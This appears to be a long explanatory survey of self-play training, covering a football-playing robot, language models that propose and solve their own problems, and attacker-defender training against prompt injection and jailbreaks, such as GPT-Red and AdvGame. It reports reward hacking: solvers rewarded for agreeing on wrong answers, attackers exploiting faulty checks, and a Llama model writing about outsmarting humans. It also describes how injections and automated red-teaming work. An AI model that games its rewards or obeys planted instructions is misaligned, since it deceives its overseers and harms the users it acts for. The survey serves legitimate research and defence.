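Running a policy on a physical robot shows whether its skills depend on errors in the simulator, because a trick like riding on boxes would fail at once. In September 2026 the robotics company Skild AI announced that a humanoid robot had learned football by self-play. According to Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the policy played against recent versions of itself in a simulator, and its only objective was to score. It could barely walk at first, but it later learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, without a separate reward for any of these. After 140 simulated years of training, the company transferred the policy to a real robot.

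Skild AI published videos of the robot playing, but no match scores, success rates or comparisons with other training methods. The videos support the claim that the policy works on a physical robot to some degree. They can't show how often it fails, or how much self-play added to the company's existing robot model, which had already learned from human videos and remote-controlled robots. Skild AI expects self-play to take robots far beyond human ability, but its announcement includes no measurements of this.

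Other researchers have combined competition with human movement more explicitly. *RoboStriker* (2026) describes humanoid boxers that first acquire a set of movement skills, then learn by self-play which to use against an opponent. Starting with these skills keeps them from inventing movements from scratch, much as AlphaStar's imitation of people limited its search. In a tournament between eight sets of boxers, an earlier version of *RoboStriker* won more often than the alternatives and moved more like a human boxer. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) reports rallies of up to 25 shots between two simulated robots, but they played each other only as a test, and the paper leaves self-play training for future work.

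Skild AI plans to apply its method to everyday tasks and speculates about much longer training in virtual homes, factories and building sites. Football is a convenient starting point because a program can easily detect when a goal is scored. Tidying a kitchen has no opponent and no score, so the designer would again have to specify what counts as success, including everything the robot must not damage.

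## Language models that set and solve their own problems

A computer can check a language model's work on code by running the code, but it has no similar way to check whether a robot has tidied a kitchen. Reinforcement learning can use checks on code as rewards, but people still have to write or collect the problems, and a model learns nothing more from problems it always solves.

Several research teams therefore train the model to write the problems too. A *proposer* sets a problem, a *solver* attempts it several times, and a program or another check marks the answers. Usually one network plays both roles, with different instructions for each. Like the adversary that builds mazes in PAIRED, the proposer has to find tasks that the solver can't do yet but could learn.

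### Three tasks from one program

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a loop around short Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 7. Hiding one of the three parts gives three kinds of task:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict 7.
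- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output 7, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In *induction*, it sees a short description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also handles pairs it hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. It stores valid problems and shows the proposer a few of them each time, with an instruction to write something different. The loop started from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

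The solver gets 1 point for a correct answer. Either role loses 0.5 points for a wrong but well-formatted response and 1 point for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward for a valid problem depends on how often the solver succeeds.

Zhao and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, one general and one specialised in code. They compared the resulting models with ones that other teams had trained on curated problems. The scores are averages over three coding and six mathematics tests.

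| Starting model | Further training | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| General | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Code | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code | AceCoder, rule-based reward | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Code | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

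The code version had the highest average of any model in the comparison, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero. Part of that lead comes from the choice of starting model. When training started from the general version, 57,000 curated problems produced better results than self-play. A model trained on 484,000 curated problems had the best mathematics score, 45.8.

All three tasks helped, and the general version averaged only 43.3 with deduction alone. Zhao and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.1 model, from another family, which once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange passage is weak evidence of what the model would do, but nobody had written or read the problems it trained on, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training still needs oversight.

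### How much to pay for a hard problem

Let p be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The most directly adversarial reward for the proposer is 1 − p, which makes the proposer's and solver's rewards add up to a fixed total. Another possible reward is p(1 − p).

| Attempts that succeed | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | Absolute Zero's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
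| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, a problem that nobody can solve earns the highest reward, and a faulty problem can earn just as much. Suppose the solver answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time. If the answer on file is right, the proposer's reward is 0.2. If the answer on file is wrong and the solver never gives it, every attempt is marked wrong and the reward is 1. Writing a wrong answer is also much easier than inventing a hard question, so the proposer will tend to learn to do that first.

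The rule p(1 − p) gives no reward when the solver's attempts all fail or all succeed. This suits how the solver learns: as in GAD, training usually favours attempts that score above their group's average, and in those two cases none do. For a pass-or-fail score, p(1 − p) is the variance, the average squared distance of an attempt's score from the group's mean, so it measures how much the solver can learn from the comparison.

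Absolute Zero gives a problem a reward of 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, but sets the reward to zero when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The program estimates p from a few attempts, so problems the solver almost never solves often earn no reward, which weakens the preference for them. With eight attempts, the solver fails every time in 43 percent of cases on a problem it has a 10 percent chance of solving per attempt. The average reward for that problem is about 0.47, slightly less than the 0.50 for a problem solved half the time. The average reward is highest for problems solved about a quarter of the time.

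No rule based only on the solver's success rate, p, can identify a pointless problem. If a program prints 0 or 1 at random, the solver will predict its output correctly 50 percent of the time. A reward of p(1 − p) is highest at that rate, yet the solver learns nothing from the problem. Absolute Zero runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, but a program that prints a random digit will still pass one time in ten.

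### Questions whose answers the proposer can document

A search can't verify an answer the way running Python code verifies an output. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless trained models to answer questions by searching an offline copy of Wikipedia, and rewarded the proposer with the plain 1 − p. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, runs searches to learn about it and writes a question that leads to it. The solver then has to find the answer with its own searches.

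Lu and colleagues recognised that the proposer could win by writing incorrect questions, so they test each question before the contest begins. The solver first gets all the documents that the proposer found and has to answer from them without searching. If it can't recover the intended answer, the system discards the question. Otherwise, the solver gets the question again without the documents. The two roles therefore cooperate on the first test before competing on the second.

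The proposer can exploit this test too. If it has found five biographies, it can generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer from those five documents but hopeless for someone searching all of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues therefore add unrelated documents from other questions to the set, so that a question has to identify its answer more precisely.

They tested these variants on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions. The scores are averages over three sets of general questions and four sets that require combining several facts.

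| Training | General questions | Several facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play, no test of questions | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Test with the proposer's documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Test with 4 unrelated documents added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Test with 7 unrelated documents added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Self-play produced almost no improvement without the test, but with it the average over all seven sets rose from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the solver against a fixed proposer raised it to 44.2. In that run the solver soon succeeded on about 90 percent of the questions, and its scores on two of the test sets then began to fall. Training the proposer helped less in Absolute Zero, where it added 1.4 points.

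The loop still depends on people and on other models. The proposer starts from answers in public training sets, so people indirectly chose the topics. Another language model determines whether the solver's answer matches the intended one.

### Separating the filter from the reward

Both systems filter the problems and reward the two roles, so their results don't show which part keeps training stable. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the filter and the rewards separately. The solver, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, had to predict what a Python program prints. The strict filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, anything with a readable format entered the training pool.

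The source of each role's reward also varied. A *grounded* solver earned a point for matching the true output. An *intrinsic* solver was not shown the true output, and each of its 16 attempts earned the fraction of attempts that gave the same answer. If 12 attempts agreed, each of those earned 0.75. The proposer earned 1 − p, with p based on the true output for a grounded proposer and on the proposer's own stated output for an intrinsic one.

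To check whether the results depended on Python, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number.

| Filter | Proposer | Solver | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 67% | 63% |
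| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed. Two different processes caused the collapses. An intrinsic solver can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct. This is especially likely with ambiguous programs, which have no clear answer to compete with the agreed one. Within about 200 steps, the solver's reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0. Once all attempts agree, training has no differences to learn from and can't correct the mistake.

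Grounded solvers collapsed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which Python stores items. These outputs changed from run to run, so even a reward based on the true output was useless.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the filter. In the artificial language, however, grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy with the filter off. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the language itself, which can't express an ambiguous program. More generally, something has to guarantee that each problem has a definite answer, and a separate filter is only one way to do so.

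### The grounded proposer paradox

With the filter off and an intrinsic solver, a proposer scored against true outputs led to a faster collapse than one scored against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this counterintuitive result the *grounded proposer paradox*. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs. A solver rewarded for agreement agrees most easily on such programs, so it sooner reaches the point where it always agrees and is wrong.

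The rewards may also contribute, because both roles are rewarded for the same errors. A grounded proposer receives the most reward when the solver is wrong, while an intrinsic solver receives full reward for agreeing on a wrong answer.

The paradox concerns only the speed of collapse, since both Python runs ended below 1 percent. In the artificial language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38 percent and the other at 18 percent, so giving the proposer better information didn't worsen the final result there. With the filter on, the same combination of grounded proposer and intrinsic solver was stable.

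Pu and colleagues also loosened the filter in steps, letting through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed, with intrinsic rewards for both roles. At 5 percent, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test problems hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65 percent when the share was 20 percent, but fell to 0.4 percent when the share was 40 percent. At that point, the average score on a broader set of tests, which included easier and less related tasks, was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

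### Problems that differ only on the surface

A strict filter prevents collapse but doesn't keep the proposer producing new problems. Late in training with this filter, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's problems entered the pool. Accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver practised on stored problems, and stopped rising after about 440 steps.

R-Zero, an earlier self-play system for mathematics, has no program to check answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If s is the share of attempts that give that answer, the proposer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, which is highest when half the attempts agree. The reward is reduced for questions whose wording overlaps with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds.

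Li and colleagues found that the wording penalty kept falling, as intended, while the questions became more repetitive in two ways that the penalty didn't measure. The proposer returned to questions from earlier rounds, and it wrote questions that looked different but needed the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits becomes one about cars and their wheels, and the solver practises the same pair of equations.

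R-Diverse compares questions by their solutions instead of their wording. A code-writing model turns each question into a short program that would solve it, replacing details such as chickens and cars with neutral variable names. A second model converts the program into a list of numbers, and similar lists indicate similar reasoning. The proposer loses reward when its question resembles any in a store of questions from all previous rounds, and 30 percent of the solver's practice questions come from that store.

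| Model | Before training | R-Zero | R-Diverse, 3 rounds | R-Diverse, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.2 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

These are averages over seven mathematics tests. After three rounds, R-Diverse was ahead by only 1.6 and 0.7 points. Its main advantage is that it kept improving for two more rounds. Five rounds is a short run, though, and the similarity measure is another proxy that a proposer could learn to get around.

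*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general measure of whether new problems are worth solving. The method trains a model on the problems and compares how surprising each token was when the model first processed it with how surprising it is after training. If the model first gave a token a probability of 1/8 and later gives it 1/2, the surprise has fallen from 3 bits to 1, so the token contained 2 bits of learnable information. A random byte contributes nothing because its probability is 1/256 both times, and text that the model could already predict also contributes nothing.

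When Liu and colleagues ran self-play on Absolute Zero's three tasks, this quantity fluctuated widely from round to round instead of rising. They argue that lasting progress needs a proposer that improves along with the solver, a model that grows or reasons for longer as its problems become richer, and a supply of outside information. Their small experiments support their explanation of the problem better than their proposed solution, since they didn't test a system with all three. They also acknowledge that the measure is new and that some learnable information may be useless for the task.

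### Bugs that no programmer would write

Problems can be valid, varied and suitably hard without resembling those that people need solved. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a Qwen2.5 code model that alternately inserted bugs into working programs and fixed them. A bug was valid if the program still ran but failed at least one of its tests. The reward favoured bugs of medium difficulty. The model earned a reward for a bug that it then fixed in some of four attempts, and a penalty for one that it fixed every time or never.

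Repair of realistic bugs still improved only at first and then declined, most clearly for bugs made by people. The tests could show that a program was broken, but almost any edit breaks a program, and few such edits resemble the mistakes programmers make, so the model was getting better at handling its own strange bugs.

Choi and colleagues corrected this with 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from four sources. In their *anchored* version, the model gets extra reward for bugs that resemble the references and also practises on some of the references. They also tried reference sets from people only and from language models only. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed at the first attempt on 127 programming tasks.

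| Training | Bugs by people | Model code edited by people | Errors by Qwen2.5 | Errors by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Anchored to bugs from people | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Anchored to model errors | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Anchored to all four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

Anchoring to all four sources raised the average from 29.1 to 36.1 percent and largely prevented the late decline. Neither part of the method did much alone, with extra practice on the references giving 29.5 percent and the reward for resemblance 30.9 percent. The improvement was much larger on bugs made by language models than on bugs made by people, where it was small. Even when all the references came from people, the gain on those bugs was 3.8 points, or about five of the 127 tasks. As few as 50 reference bugs helped, so a developer may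 need only a modest sample of real cases to keep self-play relevant.

### Starting with no knowledge at all

All these systems start from models already trained on vast amounts of human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small transformers with random weights. The *generator* writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation, and running a program produces a string of bytes. The *learner* trains to predict each next byte. Neither network trains on any outside data, such as text or images.

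Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for strings that were hard to predict, but rejected this because a program can make any string harder to predict by inserting random bytes. Their final reward measures whether training on a string would push the learner further in the direction in which it has been improving. They compare the parameter update from the new string with how the learner's parameters have changed since the halfway point of training so far.

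Suppose the learner has only two parameters, and since the halfway point the first has risen by 3 and the second hasn't changed. If training on a string would raise the first by another 2, the string scores 3 × 2 = 6. A string that would change only the second scores 0, as does one that the learner already predicts perfectly. The actual rule also rescales each parameter and ignores the sign of the result. Random bytes should score poorly because the changes they produce have no consistent direction, so they don't add up over time.

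The generator soon wrote programs with recognisable structure. By round 512, these included programs that produce Fibonacci numbers and cubic sequences, neither of which appeared among 164 million randomly drawn programs. Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data. The scores below are in bits per byte, for learners with about a million parameters. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values scores 8.

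| How the generator trained | Web text | Images | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the reward | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
| With the same rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.09 |

Self-play taught the learner something that applies to data it had never seen. When the rewards were shuffled so that they no longer matched the programs that had earned them, about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs remained on text and melodies, but only about a third remained on images. Rewarding the right programs therefore helped, but much of the benefit came from other parts of the procedure.

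With more computation C, the loss L on natural data fell along a smooth curve:

L = E + A / C^b

where E is the level that the curve approaches and b sets how fast it gets there. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about 25 percent of the remaining distance to E. Published values for models trained on text itself range from 0.048 to 0.099, or 10 to 20 percent. Self-play also had the higher exponent for images and the lower one for computer code.

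Models with similar exponents can still perform differently, because E is higher when a model has no way to learn facts such as English spelling, which practice on Fibonacci numbers can't teach. Large language models trained on ordinary text need roughly 1 bit per byte or less, though they are thousands of times bigger than these learners. A hand-designed source of artificial sentences also beat self-play on text and code, but did worse on images, music and speech.

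Cowsik and colleagues see self-play as a possible supplement to natural data. When they continued training a self-play model with 24 million parameters on real recordings, it stopped improving after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 and 588 million. The gap in loss between the two models was much smaller by the end of training. The self-play stage had a budget of 34 billion tokens, so the saving is worthwhile only if many later training runs share one self-play model. The researchers also chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on text and DNA, so the experiment relied partly on natural data.

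### New ability or better use of old ability

Researchers disagree about whether self-play gives a language model new abilities or makes it use the abilities it gained in pretraining more reliably. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the second view. In a closed loop, the same network produces the problems, solutions and verdicts, so the loop can rearrange what the weights contain but can't add facts about the world.

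Several results fit this view. Absolute Zero's gains were greater for larger code models, rising from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a weaker model, gained only 3.2. After Absolute Zero, the general 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8, almost the same as its instruction-tuned version, which averaged 46.7. In Search Self-play, a model with no instruction training gained 26.4 points, while models that other teams had already trained to search gained about 2.

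The strongest evidence may be a result that Pu and colleagues include in a table but don't highlight. With the filter on, a solver that was never told which answers were correct improved from 14 to 67 percent, close to the 71 percent of the fully grounded run. Rewarding agreement can do this if the correct answer is already the most common one. If a model gives the right output in 40 percent of its attempts and many different wrong outputs in the rest, rewarding it for agreeing with itself will make it right nearly every time. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from predictions that the model could already make.

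A network can gain ability without new facts, as AlphaGo Zero did from the rules of Go alone. The program that marks the answers also adds information, because the model often doesn't know what code will print until Python runs it. Zhao and colleagues report that their two models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics from practising only on code, whereas other teams' models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65. These gains could be new reasoning skill or mathematical ability that the starting models already had but rarely used.

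Cowsik and colleagues' experiment started from random weights, so self-play could not have been bringing out an existing ability. After seeing about eight worked examples, their learner could add two numbers given as bytes, although nobody had trained it on that task. So self-play can create ability, at least in networks with fewer than 25 million parameters. In the large pretrained models, the published gains seem to come mostly from better use of abilities the models already had. A more direct test would be to check whether self-play lets a model solve problems that it previously couldn't solve in hundreds of attempts.

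## Attackers and defenders trained together for security

A secure system has to behave correctly on inputs that an attacker chooses. Average performance on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to security, because an attacker who finds one failure can trigger it repeatedly, as KataGo's opponents did with rings of stones. Developers therefore train a second model to find such failures first, so the defender can learn from them.

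### Training on the worst input

Researchers first developed this kind of training for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. The effects of many tiny changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixel values by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the total by 0.001, but changing every pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves it by about 0.78.

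Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the defender's goal as

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters and L its loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner part searches S for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to keep that loss low. In practice, the inner search takes several small steps that increase the loss, and returns to the nearest permitted change whenever a step leaves S. The outer step then trains the classifier on the altered picture with its correct label. If the loss is low for every change in S, no permitted attack works. But the search finds only an approximate worst case, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the classifier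 is secure.

In one experiment, the attacker could change each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network classified 99.2 percent of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4 percent after a simple one-step attack. A network trained on worst-case inputs scored 98.8 percent on unaltered digits and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. Small colour photographs were much harder. An ordinary network classified 95.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, while the network trained on worst-case inputs scored 87.3 percent on unaltered photographs and 45.8 percent under attack.

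The protection depended on the attacker used in training. Networks trained against large one-step changes learned to handle only those changes and had no resistance to the multi-step search. The digit classifier's accuracy also fell sharply when the changes slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

### Instructions planted in text

A *prompt injection* is text written to make a language model follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the rules of the company that runs the service. In an indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else. A *jailbreak* is a related attack in which a user words a request to get help that the model should refuse to give.

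The min-max goal still applies to such attacks, but the inner search is harder. An attacker can write anything in an email, so designers define S by where the attacker may write rather than by how much it may change. The attacker also can't adjust a word slightly in a favourable direction, as it can a pixel, so another language model usually searches for attacks and learns by trial and error which ones succeed.

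Security researchers call the search for failures *red-teaming*. People do it well but slowly, and a model trained on a limited collection of their attacks can learn to resist only those attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call its training the largest documented safety training run. The training started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

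### One round of GPT-Red's training

In each round,

1. the training program picks a task, such as researching a question online or editing code, and one of several defender models to carry it out,
2. it chooses a place where outside content enters the task and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data,
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the draft until it is ready to submit a final version,
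4. a set of checks rejects the attack if it breaks the rules,
5. the program inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender continues from that point, and
6. both models receive rewards and train on the results.

The rules in step 4 serve as S in the min-max formula. GPT-Red may alter a single tool result, such as one page from a web search, or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions. Some tasks also require the attack to fit a particular format or length. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the information the defender needs to complete the task. In jailbreak tasks, the checks reject a conversation that already contains the forbidden material and only asks for something like a translation, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

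GPT-Red gets no reward for an invalid attack. Otherwise, it could win in ways a real attacker couldn't, such as by changing how the defender's search tool works. Ordinary programs do some of the validity checks and language models do the rest, so GPT-Red can still gain reward from mistakes in these checks.

Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often did this in tasks where a program checks whether the defender obeyed a rule. The attackers looked for ambiguous cases that the program misjudged. Suppose the rule is never to reveal a price, and the program checks this by looking for any number in the answer. An attacker can then win by asking for today's date, and training pushes the defender to avoid a harmless answer.

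### Rewards that are not exact opposites

GPT-Red earns its reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender has to resist the attack and also finish the user's task. In a simplified version with rewards of 0 and 1, the outcomes are:

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the planted instructions and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the planted instructions but abandons the task | 0 | 0 |
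| Follows the planted instructions | 1 | 0 |

This isn't a zero-sum game, because the rewards don't add up to the same total in every row. If it were, the defender would earn the full reward in the second row, and an agent that never did anything would be perfectly secure.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026, first released in December 2025), Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues point out that if the attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward, it is rewarded for causing any bad answer. It can then win by making the defender write gibberish, which is easier than getting harmful help and teaches the defender little about resisting real attacks.

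In the AdvGame system, the attacker rewords a mixture of harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning. For a harmful request, the defender earns a reward for offering a safe alternative, and the attacker earns one for getting the harmful answer. For a harmless request, the defender should help, and the attacker tries to make it hold back. Neither earns anything for gibberish. The attacker therefore has to disguise one kind of request as the other.

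Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, uses a zero-sum game. One model plays both attacker and defender, and a separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score can't be below zero. If one prompt still led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

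The theorem guarantees safety only as judged by the reward model, and only at an equilibrium that training may never reach. A defender that refuses everything also meets the condition, because it never scores below zero. Liu and colleagues therefore make half of the starting requests harmless and reward the attacker whenever the defender refuses one of those.

Paulus and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because anyone could then prompt that model to write attacks. OpenAI likewise keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

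### Attackers that settle on one trick

An attacker trained against a single defender needs only one kind of attack that works, so it is prone to mode collapse, like an image generator that produces only one kind of face. In OpenAI's early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

Training against several defenders with different strengths made this less rewarding. Suppose one defender resists attacks of type A but not type B, and another resists B but not A. An attacker that uses only type A beats only the second defender, while one that first probes each defender for weaknesses can beat both. AlphaStar's league used the same principle to prepare its main agents for many styles of play. To check whether an attacker would adapt to each defender, Wallace and colleagues trained one against nine frozen defenders, then tried each successful attack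 on the other eight. The attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders.

A defender that keeps learning also encourages variety in the attacks, because old attacks stop earning rewards. In OpenAI's experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against other defenders and were more likely to collapse. They give no figures for this comparison. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, 86.3 percent of its attacks used a single tactic out of 35. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent.

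Training the attacker also helps the defender. In a controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and one that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the third. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly all versions of the defender, so there was little sign of the cycles that can stall self-play.

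In AdvGame, other design choices mattered more than whether the attacker learned. Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and measured how often jailbreaks from two public collections succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% |
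| Judge scores each answer separately instead of comparing two | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| Latest models write the training examples, instead of running averages of recent ones | 19.9% | 49.5% |

The version with separate scores looked better than the full system during training. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to exploit the judge, which is easier when the judge sees only one answer at a time.

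Training against a learning defender doesn't always keep an attacker's strategies varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) alternated between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. They used GRPO, a common method that rewards each attempt based on how it compares with others in its group. The attackers became highly effective but settled on a few ways of framing a request. One remedy for the loss of variety left the dominant strategy unchanged, and another helped only slightly. Both encourage variety in individual words, but an attacker can change its wording while repeating the same trick, as R-Zero's proposer did when it replaced chickens and rabbits with cars. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly or adding more defenders.

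They also found that the attacker needs a head start. Without one, the defender soon dominates, because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Removing the head start raised the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender from 21.8 to 32.1 percent, although results varied widely between training runs.

### GPT-Red's results in OpenAI's tests

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI recreated a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. The defender was GPT-5.1, an older model, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human red-teamers.

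Part of that lead comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. The ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people without that ability and much better with it. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also contributed. GPT-Red also succeeded outside the test environment, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

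OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and Luna, the cheapest. The results depend heavily on the test.

| OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red, against Sol | 0.05% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
| Injections written by people for the 2025 competition | None |
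| GPT-Red's strongest attacks and whole types of task, kept out of training | From 11% to almost half, depending on the set |

The last row shows the worst result, from the test designed to be hardest. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out some collections of tasks and all agentic coding. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from getting a perfect score on some tests.

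Direct injections have a low average success rate, but the rate varies by type of attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one type that worked more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and still works up to 10 percent of the time against Sol.

In most of these tests, the attacker was GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 had already trained on its attacks. OpenAI generated those attacks after GPT-Red had finished training, so GPT-Red did not adapt to GPT-5.6. KataGo's training on ring attacks likewise protected it from the old adversary but not from newly trained ones.

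### Tests by other attackers

Adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defences that their designers tested only against fixed attacks. The open studies included some adaptive tests, with mixed results. Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of one adaptive method against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. But the success rate of an attacker that planned across several turns of conversation fell only from 76 to 66 percent. AdvGame cut the success rate of the first method from 45.0 to 7.2 percent on the 7-billion-parameter model. It did less well against attacks that use unreadable strings of characters, which its own attacker never produced, cutting their success rate from 61.6 to 25.3 percent.

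A benchmark by Gray Swan provides one outside comparison for GPT-5.6. Anthropic published the results in its report on Claude Opus 5, and Schneier (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for indirect injections.

| Model | OpenAI's tests, average success per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
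|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
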